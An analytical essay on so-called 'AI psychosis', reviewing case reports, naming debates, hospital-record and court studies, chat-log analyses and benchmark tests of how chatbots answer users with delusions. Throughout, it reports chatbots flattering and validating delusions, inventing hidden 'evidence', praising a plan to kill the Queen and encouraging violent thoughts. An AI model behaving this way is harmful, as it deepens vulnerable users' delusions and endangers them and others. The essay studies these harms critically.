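The diagnosis was also provisional. Shah and Morrin note that only long-term follow-up, watching for mood episodes while he is off drugs, could show whether he has bipolar disorder. A doctor who diagnoses a substance-induced illness is partly predicting that it won't return unless the patient uses drugs again. A diagnosis of "AI-induced psychosis" would imply a similar prediction about chatbots.

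A second patient shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. *Machine Madness* (Caldwell and Ho, 2025) describes Mr A, a 41-year-old freelance worker who called the police from a hotel because he thought "unseen forces" were targeting him over his work with AI. He had had a drug-induced psychosis before, and a urine test and hormone levels now supported his father's account that he was using cannabis and anabolic steroids. He was also sleeping very little because he was working longer and longer hours with AI.

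Caldwell and Ho think the AI use probably made Mr A's symptoms worse by keeping him awake. That is plausible, but someone becoming psychotic may also stop sleeping first and then work through the night. Mr A declined further treatment and left the next day, so nobody could observe whether his delusions faded when he stopped taking drugs or using AI.

One cause can also lead to the other. Shah and Morrin cite a patient who became psychotic after taking bromide, reportedly on a chatbot's suggestion. Doctors treating such a patient need to know about the bromide first, because it is still in the body. The chatbot's role matters more for preventing similar cases.

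### Measuring a dose of conversation

If a drug causes psychosis, larger doses should generally produce more illness. Researchers can weigh a drug, but the right way to measure exposure to a chatbot is not obvious. It could be the hours spent, the length of the longest conversation or the number of times the chatbot agreed with an unusual belief.

Dohnány and colleagues list questions for clinicians that cover several of these. They suggest asking how often the patient uses chatbots, whether the patient has customised one, and whether it has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned. The last question is probably the most informative, because an hour of praise for a revelation is a different exposure from an hour of help with a spreadsheet, even though both add the same screen time.

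Chat logs can record this kind of exposure better than a urine test records drug use, because they show what was said as well as when. But they can be incomplete. Shah and Morrin had the transcript of one conversation but could not tell whether the man had asked for flattering answers in another.

A larger problem is that patients choose how much they use a chatbot, and an illness already under way can increase that use. Dohnány and colleagues cite two studies, from OpenAI and MIT, in which heavy use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. The most isolated participants accounted for most of this association, which alone does not show which came first.

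Researchers could reduce this problem by measuring chatbot use before the first symptoms appear. They could also randomly assign healthy volunteers to either a more agreeable or a less agreeable chatbot and measure how confident the volunteers become in an ordinary mistaken belief. This experiment would test the half of the feedback loop that the simulations could not, though it could not show that chatbots cause psychosis.

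Shah and Morrin's patient reported that when he put the same prompt into a different language model, it advised him to see a doctor or other health professional. Researchers could test for such differences without volunteers by replaying patients' messages to many models and comparing how strongly each one's replies support the delusion.

### Stopping and starting again

One meaning of "withdrawal" here is the distress a person feels when a habit is interrupted. Dohnány and colleagues suggest asking patients whether they have felt distressed when they could not use their chatbot. A yes would be a sign of dependence, but it would not be evidence that the chatbot had caused a delusion.

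The other meaning is removing a suspected cause to see whether the illness improves. The hospital did this when it wrote "no ChatGPT" into the man's care plan. He improved over two weeks, but during that time he also stopped taking recreational drugs, began olanzapine, took sleeping tablets and had psychological treatment. His recovery therefore does little to show which of these changes helped.

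His later course is slightly more informative. After he went home, the restriction stayed in his care plan with his consent, but he was mildly manic when he entered a second hospital. If he kept to the restriction, some of his symptoms continued after he stopped using the chatbot. That fits a drug-induced or bipolar episode, but it does not completely rule out the chatbot as a cause, because a person who remembers being told that he was a prophet might keep believing it after the conversations stop.

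Researchers would therefore have to decide in advance how soon they expect a chatbot-related delusion to fade. Otherwise they could count a quick recovery as proof that the chatbot was responsible and a slow one as proof that its effect lasts. They would also need a comparison group. For instance, hospitals could introduce chatbot restrictions at different times, in random order, and compare how quickly similar patients recover with and without them.

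The strongest evidence in a single patient would come from re-exposure. If delusions faded each time someone stopped using a chatbot and came back each time they started again, coincidence would be unlikely. No doctor could ethically give a recovering patient a chatbot that praised his delusions, but some patients will go back to one on their own, and their chat logs will show when.

Even then, a patient may return to the chatbot because he is already becoming manic, so researchers would need evidence that he was well when he started using it again. They would also have to check whether he had stopped his medication, lost sleep or taken drugs.

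The chatbot may also have changed. Shah and Morrin's patient had used ChatGPT-4o, and he believes that some newer versions have become less human, perhaps to protect people like him. He has also learned to distrust the kind of reassurance it gave him. If a patient like him returned to a newer chatbot and stayed well, that would be weak evidence about the risk to someone using the old one for the first time.

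## How "AI psychosis" got its name

The name "AI psychosis" was in the headlines by the summer of 2025, months before psychiatrists published a detailed case of a delusion that had developed in conversation with a chatbot. The idea behind the name was older and came from a Danish psychiatrist who had no cases to report.

### Østergaard's prediction

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a professor at Aarhus University, experimented with ChatGPT after its release in late 2022. In the university's article *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*, he recalls a "gut feeling" that chatbots could be risky for people prone to delusions. He set out this concern in an August 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*.

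Talking to a chatbot feels like talking to a person, although the user knows it is a machine. *ChatGPT psychosis?* (Dolan, 2025) summarises Østergaard's argument that this contradiction could set off psychosis in people already predisposed to it, especially if the chatbot confirmed their strange ideas. He had no patients to describe, so he imagined some. One believed that a foreign intelligence agency was spying on him through the chatbot, and another that he and ChatGPT had devised a plan to save the planet.

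Østergaard asked only about delusions in people prone to them. The name journalists later chose refers to psychosis as a whole and isn't limited to people prone to delusions.

### The headlines of 2025

For nearly two years the editorial had few readers. Then its monthly views rose from about 100 in May 2025 to more than 1,300 in June, as newspapers and magazines began publishing stories like the ones Østergaard had imagined.

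Rolling Stone reported on a man who thought ChatGPT was a divine mentor after it gave him titles such as "spiral starchild". The New York Times described Eugene Torres, a Manhattan accountant who talked to ChatGPT for up to 16 hours a day. It told him he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in a false world to wake it from within. In late June the website Futurism used the phrase "ChatGPT psychosis" in a headline about people who had been jailed or committed to hospital. That spring OpenAI had withdrawn an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, so flattery was an obvious suspected cause.

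By August the phrase was common enough to need explaining. Hart (2025), in the Time article *Chatbots Can Trigger a Mental Health Crisis*, described "ChatGPT psychosis" and "AI psychosis" as informal shorthand.

Østergaard published a second editorial that month. Chatbot users, and especially their relatives, had been writing to him with similar stories. He said he was "quite certain" that chatbots could cause delusions, but called his opinion uninteresting until someone tested it. This caution was sensible, because people who already suspected a chatbot were especially likely to write to the psychiatrist who had predicted the problem. He asked for case reports by clinicians, interviews with patients and experiments with volunteers.

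The name then entered professional publications. In October, *Psychiatric News*, the newspaper of the American Psychiatric Association, carried a special report by the psychiatrist Adrian Preda on "AI-induced psychosis". The full title of *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions* (Hudon and Stip, 2025) includes "AI psychosis", but the paper explains that the term is only a descriptive label. The National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* also uses the label but notes that it is not a clinical diagnosis. Readers who see only the titles can easily miss these disclaimers.

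### The woman who looked for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the first detailed clinical cases. Ms. A was a 26-year-old medical professional diagnosed with depression, anxiety and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. She took venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and methylphenidate, a stimulant. She had never been manic or psychotic.

After 36 hours on call with little or no sleep, she began using GPT-4o, her first chatbot. Along with ordinary questions, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find. She stayed up a second night, gave the chatbot more details about him and urged it to use "magical realism energy".

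ChatGPT warned her that it could not replace her brother and that nobody could download his whole consciousness. It also listed traces of his life online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, which she could use to build an AI that talked like him. As she grew more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something."

A few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. She was agitated, her speech was rapid and jumped between ideas, and she believed that ChatGPT was testing her and that she could communicate with her brother. Her doctors stopped the stimulant, gradually withdrew the antidepressant and tried several antipsychotics. Her delusions cleared, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of unspecified psychosis, though her doctors had not ruled out bipolar disorder.

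Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot clearly helped to form her delusions. The transcript supports this, since ChatGPT gave her clues and encouragement, although the original idea was hers. It is less clear that she would have stayed well without it. Stimulants occasionally cause psychosis, and antidepressants and lack of sleep can each bring on mania in people with bipolar disorder. She was already taking both drugs when she fell ill, so the chatbot was the most recent change in her life, but Pierre and colleagues do not report whether she had gone so long without sleep before.

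Her relapse came after she returned to ChatGPT, but it does not clearly identify a cause because her medication and sleep had also changed. Her outpatient psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the other two drugs. She named ChatGPT Alfred, after Batman's butler, and asked it for therapy. Three months after leaving hospital, she slept badly because of air travel and again believed she was in touch with her brother. She also thought ChatGPT was taking over her phone. She recovered after three days in hospital on the same antipsychotic.

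*Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) lists the case as demonstrating relapse when a patient returned to a chatbot after stopping antipsychotics. This is too strong, because she had resumed the stimulant and the antidepressant too, and was losing sleep again. ChatGPT had also switched to a newer model, GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues acknowledge that her second set of delusions arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement, which they see as supporting the view that its role was coincidental.

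### How agreement builds a belief

The first conversation is better evidence of how sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, can strengthen a belief. Ms. A started with a question. A friend might have asked when she had last slept. ChatGPT rejected the most extreme version of her idea but accepted the rest, and listed places where her brother had left traces. Her next message therefore started from a stronger belief, and the details she added made the following reply more specific to her brother and so more persuasive. When ChatGPT later told her she was not crazy, it dismissed the doubt that might have made her stop.

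Augustin and colleagues divide this process into three parts. The chatbot copies the user's words and style (linguistic alignment), produces material tailored to the user's life and ideas ("hyperpersonalized generation"), and validates what the user says without checking it against reality. They suggest that together these create an "amplification spiral", a phrase they took from people who had been through one.

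Some evidence supports the first part. Augustin and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o, in which the model adapted strongly to the user's first message and users gradually adapted their language to the model's. But the study measured wording, and people can pick up a chatbot's phrases without adopting its opinions.

The material a chatbot tailors to a user may matter more than its flattery. Stein-Erik Soelberg, an American who later killed his mother and himself, asked ChatGPT to search a receipt from a Chinese restaurant for hidden messages. It praised his "great eye" and supposedly found references to his mother, a former girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic symbol. The invented references gave him what looked like evidence for his suspicion, which simple agreement would not have done.

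A chatbot will also keep discussing the subject long after a friend would have changed it or lost patience. Augustin and colleagues mention a press report about a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours in such conversations.

Therapists try to do the opposite. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) explain in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that a therapist combines support with gentle confrontation. With a frightened patient, the therapist acknowledges the fear without confirming the belief behind it, and suggests other explanations. A chatbot that only supports the patient leaves out the confrontation.

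Pierre and colleagues suggest two warning signs: immersion, when conversations with the chatbot crowd out conversations with people, and "deification", when the user treats the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence. They recommend teaching people more about AI. That may help other users, but their own patient, Ms. A, had worked with language models and understood how they operate, and this knowledge did not protect her after two nights without proper sleep.

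### Rival names

Most of the proposed names are meant to correct one fault in "AI psychosis". James MacCabe, a professor of psychosis studies at King's College London, objected to the word "psychosis" because the reported cases involved delusions but hardly any of its other signs. In September 2025 he told Wired that "AI delusional disorder" would be better. O'Toole (2025) recorded the suggestion in *AI psychosis, AI delusional disorder*, on the mailing list of the American Dialect Society, whose members track new words.

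Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, disagree with MacCabe about the patients. They think many reported delusions are more bizarre and far more disruptive to people's lives than those in delusional disorder. They prefer "AI-induced psychosis" because it links the symptoms to the technology that precipitated them. But they also write that "induced" does not assert a cause, and that chatbots may only supply the subject of an existing illness. These positions are hard to reconcile, because most readers will take "induced" to name a cause, as it does in "substance-induced psychosis".

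"AI-associated delusions" is a more cautious term, since "associated" means only that two things occur together. Augustin and colleagues define it more narrowly, as persistent false beliefs that a person and an AI build together over sustained interaction. That definition assumes a process that researchers still need to demonstrate.

Au Yeung and colleagues define "AI psychosis" as the onset or worsening of psychological or psychiatric symptoms after intense or prolonged AI use. According to Nielsen and Osler, Au Yeung and colleagues consider "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" more precise (an LLM is a large language model, the technology behind chatbots). This term avoids the word "psychosis", but it could describe almost any kind of distress, and it still names a cause.

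Ms. A's case is a useful test, because a name for this illness ought at least to fit one of its first published patients.

| Name | Does Ms. A fit? |
|---|---|
| "AI psychosis", as Au Yeung and colleagues define it | Yes, but so does a user whose ordinary anxiety worsened |
| AI-induced psychosis | Unknown, because nobody can separate the chatbot from the drugs and lost sleep |
| AI-associated delusions, as Augustin and colleagues define them | Probably in the first episode, but hardly in the second |
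| AI delusional disorder | No, because her speech and thinking were also disturbed and she recovered within days |
| LLM-induced psychological destabilisation | Yes, if the chatbot was a cause |

### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object

Matthew Flathers, Spencer Roux and John Torous took a different approach in The Lancet Digital Health in 2026. They classified what the chatbot did instead of naming an illness. Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis, explains their four roles in an interview, Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?*

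A chatbot is a catalyst if it triggers psychotic symptoms in someone with no history of psychotic illness. A possible example is a 47-year-old Canadian man, apparently the one who spent 300 hours talking to a chatbot. According to Hudon and Stip, he became convinced he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory after ChatGPT repeatedly praised his ideas. But his case is known mainly from press reports, which may leave out a family history of psychosis or other risk factors. Torous thinks true catalyst cases are possible but very hard to prove.

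A chatbot acts as an amplifier when it makes an existing illness worse. Torous imagines a patient who is managing a mental illness well until a romance with a chatbot keeps her awake all night. She also sees fewer people, and her illness gets worse.

A chatbot acting as a co-author helps the user develop a story that leads to dangerous action. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. His chatbot "girlfriend" on the app Replika had called his plan "very wise".

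The chatbot is the object of a delusion when the delusion is about the chatbot. Torous describes someone who is developing schizophrenia and decides that a chatbot has supernatural powers. Taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia, because the illness does not depend on it.

These distinctions are useful for treatment. If the chatbot is an amplifier, the doctor has a reason to limit its use and restore the patient's sleep, while knowing that it is an object mostly helps the doctor decide what to ask about. A chatbot can also have several roles in one patient's illness. ChatGPT was at least a co-author of Ms. A's first delusions, and in her second episode it became an object when she thought it was taking over her phone.

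The catalyst role is harder to apply, because a doctor would need to know whether the patient would have stayed well without the chatbot. Torous would still like colleagues to ask whether the AI was the catalyst rather than whether the patient has "AI psychosis". Their answer would at least be an explicit claim about cause, which other researchers can challenge.

### Nielsen and Osler's case against the label

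Nielsen and Osler think that "AI psychosis" groups very different conditions under one name. It covers both people whose existing illness got worse and people who fell ill for the first time, with experiences ranging from supposed contact with angels to love for a chatbot. Au Yeung and colleagues' definition could even include a person with an anxiety disorder who worries more and sleeps less. That person is not psychotic, because they still share other people's reality and usually know that their worry is excessive.

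They also argue that the label groups patients by the content of their delusions, which Jaspers had warned against. This is a good objection if doctors reserve the name for delusions about AI, but the more common usage requires only that a chatbot was involved. Soelberg's delusion was that his mother was poisoning him, and the Canadian's was about mathematics. The label groups such people by circumstance, so the objection does not apply to them. Nielsen and Osler's complaint that the illnesses differ still applies, as does their warning that "induced" makes a complicated cause sound simple.

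Nielsen and Osler also worry that the label will lead people to treat ordinary behaviour as illness. Companies design chatbots to hold attention and encourage attachment, so becoming attached may be a predictable response, much as cinema audiences grieve for fictional characters without being diagnosed with anything. They fear that people attached to a chatbot will hide it from friends and doctors to avoid being thought psychotic, and so miss the chance of early help.

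People in the technology industry use "AI psychosis" as slang for overexcitement about AI, for example in someone who talks of nothing else or expects it to solve every problem. Anyone who tracks the illness by counting mentions of the phrase will therefore count jokes and insults too. The slang may also make it harder for patients and doctors to discuss the illness without the phrase sounding flippant.

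Nielsen and Osler concede that the label has one advantage, since an alarming name draws attention to companies that release persuasive products with few safeguards. Where regulation is weak, this may be one of the few ways to put pressure on them. Public complaints about flattery seem to have led OpenAI to make GPT-5 less agreeable. But users complained that the model was cold, and within weeks the company restored some of the warmth. If agreeable models keep customers, an alarming name may not be enough to make companies change them.

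The name's political usefulness also does not make it accurate. Excited delirium lasted for decades as a diagnosis partly because it was useful in court. Campaigners can publish transcripts, which are specific and hard to dismiss, without claiming that the people in them share a disease.

### Existential drift

Nielsen and Osler nevertheless think long relationships with chatbots may affect people in a new way. Other researchers had described "epistemic drift", in which a person gradually trusts shared knowledge less and the chatbot more. Nielsen and Osler propose a deeper change, "existential drift", which affects a person's whole sense of what is real and ordinary.

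Their argument draws on phenomenology, the branch of philosophy that studies the structure of experience. People take the world to be real partly because others also live in it and see it from different positions. A friend's perspective can supplement or correct one's own. A chatbot seems like another person but has no position of its own, because it produces replies that fit what the user has written. The user feels that they share a world with someone, but doesn't get the correction another person could provide.

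Some users might notice a widening gap between their life with the chatbot and other people's lives. Others might not, because the chatbot's companionship hides their growing isolation. Nielsen and Osler compare this to joining a cult, except that the chatbot user has no fellow members. They do not regard existential drift as an illness in itself, and they think a person would probably need other vulnerabilities to become psychotic.

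They call the idea speculative, and it would be hard to test. People who do not notice the drift cannot report it in an interview, so researchers would need to ask friends or look for changes in years of chat logs. The drift is also likely to affect mainly people who are already isolated or unwell, which raises the old problem of telling a cause from an early symptom.

### From the air loom to the chatbot

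Chatbot delusions may be less new than claimed, because people have had delusions about machines for two centuries, going back to James Tilly Matthews and his "air loom". In 1919 the psychoanalyst Viktor Tausk described patients who blamed their thoughts and movements on "influencing machines". *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* (Bokhari, Osman and colleagues, 2026) traces these themes from the air loom to the smartphone.

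Hospital records of 120 Slovenian patients between 1881 and 2000 show that delusions of outside influence and control became more common after the arrival of radio and television. American records from 1913 to 1999 show a similar rise in delusions about technology. At one American clinic, 104 of 201 patients who had delusions between 2016 and 2024 had delusions involving technology, and the odds of a patient's delusions involving technology rose by about 15 per cent a year. Some patients elsewhere had delusions about the internet although they had never used it.

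Bokhari and colleagues conclude that technology changes what delusions are about but not their basic kinds, such as persecution and control. This supports Nielsen and Osler, who borrow the phrase "old wine in new bottles". But these studies counted themes among people who were already patients, so they cannot show whether radio made anyone ill or whether chatbots do.

The usual reply, which Au Yeung and colleagues also give, is that a chatbot answers its user. Torous can convincingly tell a patient that the television is not talking to him, because television is one-way, but he cannot say the same about a chatbot. Carlbring and Andersson also make this point, although they regard "AI psychosis" as a modern form of a familiar illness. Augustin and colleagues go further and hypothesize a shift from delusions about technology to delusions that people construct with it, but they do not claim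 to know whether the mechanism is new or an old one made stronger.

Ms. A's transcript supports the reply as far as one case can. A radio could have given her a delusion about her brother's voice, but it could not have searched for his traces, answered her questions or told her she was not crazy. Dohnány and colleagues' comparison with folie à deux depends on the same difference.

A new process may still produce a known illness. When doctors established that smoking causes lung cancer, they did not need to rename the disease. Some patients who fall ill after long chatbot conversations may have acute and transient psychotic disorder, as Nielsen and Osler suspect, while others may have schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. The chatbot could play an important part in each case even if the patients have different diseases.

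## What the clinical evidence on chatbots and delusions shows

Ms. A's transcript shows how one delusion grew, but not how many people have had a similar experience or whether she would have fallen ill anyway. Researchers have since looked for similar cases in hospital records and court decisions, read hundreds of thousands of chat messages, and tested how chatbots answer people with delusions. They have good evidence that chatbots encourage some users' delusions, but much weaker evidence about whether this makes people ill.

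### Patients in hospital records

Clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions, so Zachary Bergson and colleagues searched the hospital's records. They published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), 215,712 people received mental health care there between 1 December 2022 and 15 April 2026. The researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013 per cent, as having "AI psychosis", which they defined as psychosis linked to chatbot use.

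An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, explains the method. The team searched for words such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", then discarded records that had nothing to do with AI or whose main diagnosis did not include psychosis. Three raters read the remaining patients' notes and found 73 patients who met the study's criteria. Besides the 28 cases, 17 patients had used chatbots without apparent effect, and another 28 had delusions about AI but no record of using it. Counting this last group as cases would have doubled the total. Some of these patients may still have used a chatbot, because notes include only what staff asked about and thought worth writing down.

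The 0.013 per cent is a share of 215,712 patients treated for all kinds of mental health problems, many of whom may never have used a chatbot. It therefore does not measure the risk to chatbot users or the share of psychotic patients whose illness involved a chatbot. It probably understates how often chatbots were involved, since staff did not ask everyone. But it could overstate how often chatbots did harm, because a link in the notes does not prove that the chatbot was a cause.

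In the earlier version, the researchers called "AI psychosis" an infrequent but real phenomenon, and Dolan (2026) repeated the idea in the headline *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*. The patients were real, but the raters had selected them because a chatbot was involved, so the study could not show that they had a distinct illness.

Of the 28 patients, 61 per cent were in their first episode of psychosis, compared with 29 per cent of those who had delusions about AI without using it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages are "hungry for answers" about their strange experiences, which makes them vulnerable to a chatbot that supplies answers. This is plausible, but there are more ordinary explanations. People in a first episode tend to be young, and young people use chatbots more. Doctors also probably take a fuller history of the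 previous months from a new patient than from one they have treated for ten years.

The raters also classified the chatbot's role as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object. They judged it an amplifier, worsening existing symptoms, in 64 per cent of cases and the object of the delusion in 21 per cent. The other two roles accounted for only about four patients. So the raters usually thought the illness had begun before the chatbot became important, even in patients who had never been psychotic before. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) consider it equally plausible that early symptoms lead to heavy chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse. The ratings are uncertain, however, because nobody has validated the scale and hospital notes may not record when the first symptoms appeared.

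Torous, who helped devise the four roles, had expected a wave of such patients after reading the news, but told the Harvard Gazette that it never came. His experience is consistent with Vanderbilt's, because 28 patients in that period is about one every six weeks at a large medical centre, and a clinic could easily see none.

Østergaard, who had predicted the problem in 2023, led a similar search in Denmark. His team covered 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of one Danish region between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched more than ten million notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings, and found matches for 126 patients. Two researchers read these notes independently, discussed the doubtful ones and agreed that chatbot use might have harmed 38 patients. Eleven of the 38 had delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had harmed themselves,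 and five had eating disorders. The notes also described 32 patients who had used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

The eleven patients with delusions make up 0.020 per cent of the Danish total, close to Vanderbilt's figure. But both teams measured how often staff wrote about chatbots, and the Danish criteria included patients whose delusions were merely about a chatbot. Østergaard told Aarhus University's *New research* that the cases were only the tip of the iceberg. He is probably right that staff missed many, but they must have missed even more cases of harmless use. A nurse has more reason to record that a chatbot confirmed a patient's paranoia than that it helped him write a letter. The notes therefore cannot show what share of patients' chatbot use is harmful.

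The number of Danish notes about chatbots rose over time, and Østergaard attributes part of the rise to greater awareness among staff. That awareness should have affected his study less than Vanderbilt's, because the Danish search ended on 12 June 2025, just as headlines about "AI psychosis" were beginning, and Vanderbilt's covered another ten months when the term was in the news.

### The timing of GPT-4o

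Twenty-four of the 28 Vanderbilt cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers linked this to the model's sycophancy. That period made up 57 per cent of the study window. If the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in it, and the chance of 24 or more would have been roughly one in 800.

But the number of users was also growing fast. ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*). By late February 2026 it had 900 million, according to CTV News (*OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*). If growth was steady between those dates, about 90 per cent of ChatGPT use during the study came after GPT-4o's release, so about 25 of the 28 cases would be expected after the release even if every model were equally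 risky.

This estimate is rough because it applies worldwide figures to one hospital in Tennessee, but it removes most of the evidence the dates gave against GPT-4o. The search term "ChatGPT" also matched for only about half of the 28 patients, so some may have used another company's chatbot. OpenAI withdrew its notoriously flattering GPT-4o update in spring 2025, nearly a year after the model's original release. A better test would check whether the monthly number of cases per user rose and fell with particular versions.

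### Delusions about AI in court

*Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry* (Hudon and Pagé, 2026) examines 29 Quebec court and tribunal decisions about people with psychotic illnesses whose delusions involved AI or related technology. Each decision discussed whether the person was dangerous or should be detained. The researchers asked whether people were more violent when AI was central to the delusion, for instance when they believed it controlled their actions, than when it was a minor detail.

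Violence towards others occurred in 12 of the 15 cases where AI was central to the delusions and eight of the 14 where it was not. The odds of violence were 2.9 times as high in the first group, but the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from 0.6 to 13, so the difference could easily be chance. Hudon and Pagé conclude that central AI delusions appear not to be independently associated with more violence. A safer conclusion is that 29 cases are too few to tell, as they acknowledge elsewhere.

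They did find a strong link between AI being central to a case and violence that the decision attributed to beliefs about AI, which occurred in nine of the 15 central cases and two of the others. This link is close to true by definition, because one of their reasons for calling AI central was that the person used it to justify his or her own behaviour. Some of the published totals are also inconsistent. The number of cases in which a tribunal found a significant risk to the public is 22 in one place and 18 in another.

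The study provides little evidence about chatbots, since a person can believe that AI is watching him without ever having used a chatbot. It also does not show how often people with AI-related delusions become violent, because cases reached a tribunal only when someone had raised the question of danger or treatment. It is more informative about the tribunals, which based their decisions mainly on familiar factors, such as earlier violence, drug use and whether the person accepted treatment, and rarely on the AI content of the delusion.

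### How chatbots answer people with delusions

Chat logs show what happened before a patient reached a hospital or court. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) draws on 391,562 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them psychologically. Many came from a support group, and some had already appeared in the news. One participant discussed drugs and supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church.

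The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample themselves. The model agreed with them moderately well (kappa 0.57), about as well as they agreed with one another (0.61). It labelled 15.5 per cent of the users' messages as showing signs of delusional thinking. Over 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages contained some form of sycophancy, and in 21 per cent the chatbot presented itself as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

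These figures describe conversations that the researchers already knew had gone wrong. The researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions and had no comparable set of ordinary conversations. A chatbot that flattered everyone would have flattered these 19 people too, so the 80 per cent figure cannot show that flattery caused their delusions. Moore and colleagues found that messages about romance or the chatbot's sentience were more common in longer conversations, but they accept that such messages may prolong a conversation or result from a long one.

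A later study, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), reused the logs of 18 participants to test newer chatbots. The researchers took 589 extracts of up to about 20 messages and gave each model the real conversation up to one of the user's messages. The model wrote the next reply, and another language model checked it for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm. The user's next message came from the original log, so every model received the same user messages.

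| Who wrote the replies | Average rate of delusional behaviours |
|---|---|
| Original chatbots, mostly GPT-4o | 86% |
| Grok 4.20, without extended reasoning | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% |
| GPT-4o, tested again | 50% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 32% |
| GPT-5.4 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11% |

The original chatbots did so badly partly because the researchers had selected their worst replies. GPT-4o scored much lower when it answered the same messages again, so the fall from 50 to 16 per cent is a fair measure of OpenAI's progress. Newer and larger models were not always better, since the older GPT-4 Turbo did better than GPT-4o. A low score in the table also did not guarantee safety. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, had a rate of about 13 per cent, but it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 63 per cent for GPT-5.4.

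The length of the conversation also mattered. When the researchers placed 350 earlier messages before the extracts, the chatbot failed to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts 41 per cent of the time, up from 30 per cent. The extracts themselves were the same, so the earlier messages must have changed the replies. This helps to explain why some people receive dangerous answers after weeks of talking to a chatbot that would have answered a new user sensibly.

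Tests with invented users have had similar results. Au Yeung and colleagues tested models on Psychosis-bench, a set of scenarios modelled on press reports. Every model reinforced delusions to some degree, and on average the models offered help or a warning in only about 40 per cent of the turns that called for it. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* (2026), by Elaine Shen and colleagues, tested three versions of ChatGPT with psychotic and ordinary messages, and clinicians rated the replies blind. All three versions often answered the psychotic messages badly, though GPT-5 did better than the free version, which most people use. According to the JAMA Network's summary, people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor, which could make them more likely to use the free version.

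OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) also reports improvement in the company's own tests. Clinicians judged that an updated GPT-5 gave 39 per cent fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about mental health. They agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, before correction for chance, so even experts have no settled view of the right reply.

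All these tests examine only the chatbot's replies. They show that many models will encourage a delusion, which is reason enough to improve the models, but they do not measure how much that encouragement affects the person reading it.

### How many users would fall ill anyway

A review that pooled studies published between 2002 and 2017 estimated 26.6 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people a year. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users. If they fall ill at the ordinary rate:

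1,200,000,000 × 26.6 ÷ 100,000 ≈ 319,000 new cases a year

So about 320,000 of these users would develop a psychotic illness within a year even if chatbots had no effect. Nearly all of them would have used a chatbot shortly before they fell ill, because they use one every week. If only one in a hundred had also discussed their strange new beliefs with it at length, there would be about 3,200 cases a year much like those in the newspapers.

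The estimate is rough. The margin of error in the pooled rate alone gives a range of 264,000 to 380,000. Most of the studies came from Europe and covered people aged 18 to 64, and rates differed as much as tenfold between places. The calculation also leaves out people who were already ill and relapsed. Including them would raise the number of coincidences.

By the same arithmetic, a real effect could go unnoticed. If chatbots raised each user's risk by a tenth, they would cause about 32,000 extra cases a year worldwide. A city of a million people would normally have about 266 new patients a year. If half its residents used chatbots, it would have about 13 more, and the total can vary by that much from year to year by chance.

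The transcripts are still relevant despite this calculation, because a chatbot that tells a patient she is not crazy may harm her by worsening or prolonging an illness that would have begun anyway.

### OpenAI's 0.07 per cent

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 560,000 people. The estimate includes users who show these signs whatever the cause, so it does not measure how many people ChatGPT has made psychotic.

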